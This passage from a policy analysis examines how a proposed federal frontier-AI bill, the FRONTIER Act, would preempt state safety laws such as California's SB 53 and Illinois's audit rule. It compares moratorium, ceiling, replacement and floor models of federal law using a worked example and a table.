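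Replacing state duties with federal ones is fair only if the federal duties cover what the state ones did, and the FRONTIER Act as introduced leaves some gaps. It would require a safety plan only from developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over the previous three years. A company with $600 million in annual revenue that had spent $900 million on AI over that period must publish a plan in California today. The bill would not require a plan from that company and would stop California from requiring one. The bill's preemption clause also protects developers of models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, even though the bill gives those developers no duties.

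That second gap could widen because the bill would let the Commerce Department raise the computation threshold but not lower it. If better methods made smaller models dangerous, as California's legislature anticipated, the department would need a new act of Congress to cover them, and the bill would bar states from requiring plans or audits in the meantime.

The bill's timing creates another gap, because developers would have up to a year after enactment to publish their safety plans, but the clause on state laws has no delayed start. Congress could fix this by adding one sentence to the bill. According to Capitol Releases, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute praised the bill as the strongest federal proposal so far, but asked Congress not to preempt state laws until their federal replacements are ready.

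The clause's wording would also lead to lawsuits. California could argue that SB 53's duties are not "new" because they were in force before the bill, although the sponsors plainly mean to displace them. SB 53's ban on retaliating against whistleblowers would probably survive, since it does not require developers to make disclosures, undergo audits or report incidents. A state ban on training large models might also survive. Read literally, the bill would stop Illinois from requiring an audit or a license but not from forbidding the training altogether, though a court might hold that such a ban conflicted with the federal scheme.

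The June draft's duties and its freeze on state laws would both have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. Keith's account of the December discussion attributes the same limit to the FRONTIER Act, but the bill's preemption clause, as introduced, has no expiry date and would bind the states until Congress repealed or amended it. An expiry date would at least have forced legislators who wanted preemption to justify it again in light of what they had learned.

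### The November revision

On November 19, Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would let stricter state laws stand. The bill would also widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new ones, according to Politico reporting summarized in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

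The midterm elections had changed her position. In January, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They can pass a bill in the House without Republican votes, but they are four votes short of the 60 needed to end debate in the Senate. Overriding a Trump veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, including at least 11 Republican senators. Neither a floor nor a ceiling can become law without Republican support. At the December discussion, neither Fiefia nor Butler expected Congress to enact a comprehensive AI law within a year.

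EPIC favors a federal floor because it sees state laws as a source of good rules. Butler has argued since 2025 that the "one rule" proposals offered no actual rule, and that nobody had shown that AI companies couldn't comply with state laws. He would leave courts to resolve any direct conflict between state and federal law. If Congress matched the strongest state protections, as he wants, companies would in practice face one standard, which would remove most of the industry's complaint about differing rules.

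Industry would gain less from a lower floor, because a company would have to meet the federal duties, the Illinois audit requirement and anything stricter that a fourth state added. Schruers, who speaks for large technology companies, said at the same discussion that the aim was a harmonized national approach, not preemption "for its own sake." By that standard, a floor is worth little unless states choose not to go beyond it.

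### Comparing the four kinds of federal law

A moratorium bars state rules without setting a federal rule. A ceiling sets a federal rule and bars stricter state rules, but a state may enforce a matching one. A replacement bars even matching state rules, as the July version of the FRONTIER Act does within its three areas. A floor bars only state rules weaker than the federal one.

The table assumes that developers apply the Illinois audit nationwide, so that everyone now lives under A.

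| Federal law | Rule in practice | Worse off than now | Dissenters inside a state | Effects across state lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium | N | Ana, Ben | Dev is free of state duties; Ana has no protection anywhere | Ends the burden and leaves the danger |
| Ceiling at T | T | Ana, Ben | Dev is safe from stricter rules; Ana has a minimum | Limits how far one state can bind others |
| Replacement at A | A | Nobody | Neither can get a different rule by moving or by winning a state election | Everyone who lives under the rule is represented in Congress |
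| Floor at T | A, while Illinois keeps its audit | Nobody | Ana has a minimum; Dev has no protection from a strict state | One state can still bind the rest |

Only a floor or an equally strict replacement escapes a veto if the baseline is the present. If the baseline is N, Dev rejects everything except the moratorium. A replacement at A would also prevent Ana from campaigning for a license (L) in her own state, a loss not shown in the table.

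The effects across state lines favor the industry's side more than the other tests do. In the earlier example of two states whose ideal rules have strictness 2 and 6, the total loss is 16 if the strict state's rule governs both. A uniform federal rule of strictness x causes a total loss of

(x − 2)² + (6 − x)²

which is below 16 for every x between 2 and 6. Congress could therefore choose a fairly poor compromise and still do better than letting the strict state decide for everyone. A floor of 4 would not help if the strict state kept its rule at 6, because the total would stay at 16. But a ceiling of 1, weaker than even the mild state wants, would raise the loss to 26, and a moratorium would raise it to 40.

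The best argument for displacing state laws thus supports a decent federal rule but gives almost no support to a moratorium. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey cited by Hendrix, 65 percent of Americans, and 53 percent of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. If the survey is even roughly right, a rule of strictness 0 is probably outside the range in which a uniform rule helps.

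### Who decides which law is "more protective"?

A floor requires someone to compare state and federal law, and accounts of Trahan's outline differ on the standard for that comparison. Broadband Breakfast reports that state laws "more protective" than the bill would survive, while Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* describes laws "at least as protective". If a state copied the federal rule so that its own officials could enforce it, its law would be preempted under the first wording but not the second.

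The two laws are hard to compare because each is stricter in some respects. California protects whistleblowers and requires plans from some companies that the FRONTIER Act would not cover. The federal bill would require reports of stolen weights, which California does not, and would let an official halt a model. A judge comparing the laws as wholes would have to weigh whistleblower protections against emergency orders. If she compared them clause by clause, each state could keep its strictest provisions, and developers would have to follow the strictest version of every duty.

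A more burdensome rule may also protect people less. New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports gets information to officials sooner than California's, but a company may know very little by then. Publishing more of an audit lets outsiders check it but may also help attackers find weaknesses.

Older federal laws differ on who decides whether a state law is strict enough to stand. Federal medical privacy rules preserve "more stringent" state laws and list the ways a law can qualify, and courts apply that list when someone sues. That takes years, during which a company may not know which law it must follow. For car emissions, California must find that its standards, taken together, are at least as protective as the federal ones, and then ask the Environmental Protection Agency for a waiver. The agency withdrew part of a waiver under Trump in 2019 and restored it under Biden in 2022. If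 the Commerce Department had the same power over state laws on frontier AI, an administration that opposed state regulation could block stricter state laws without changing the statute.

Congress could avoid some disputes over what states may add to federal rules by listing the permitted additions, such as audits, shorter deadlines or coverage of smaller developers, instead of using a general phrase that others must interpret. In Illinois, a state agency already decides whether a federal standard can substitute for the state's own. If Congress set a federal floor and let a federal body judge whether state laws met it, Illinois and the federal government could each be entitled to decide whether the other's law was good enough.
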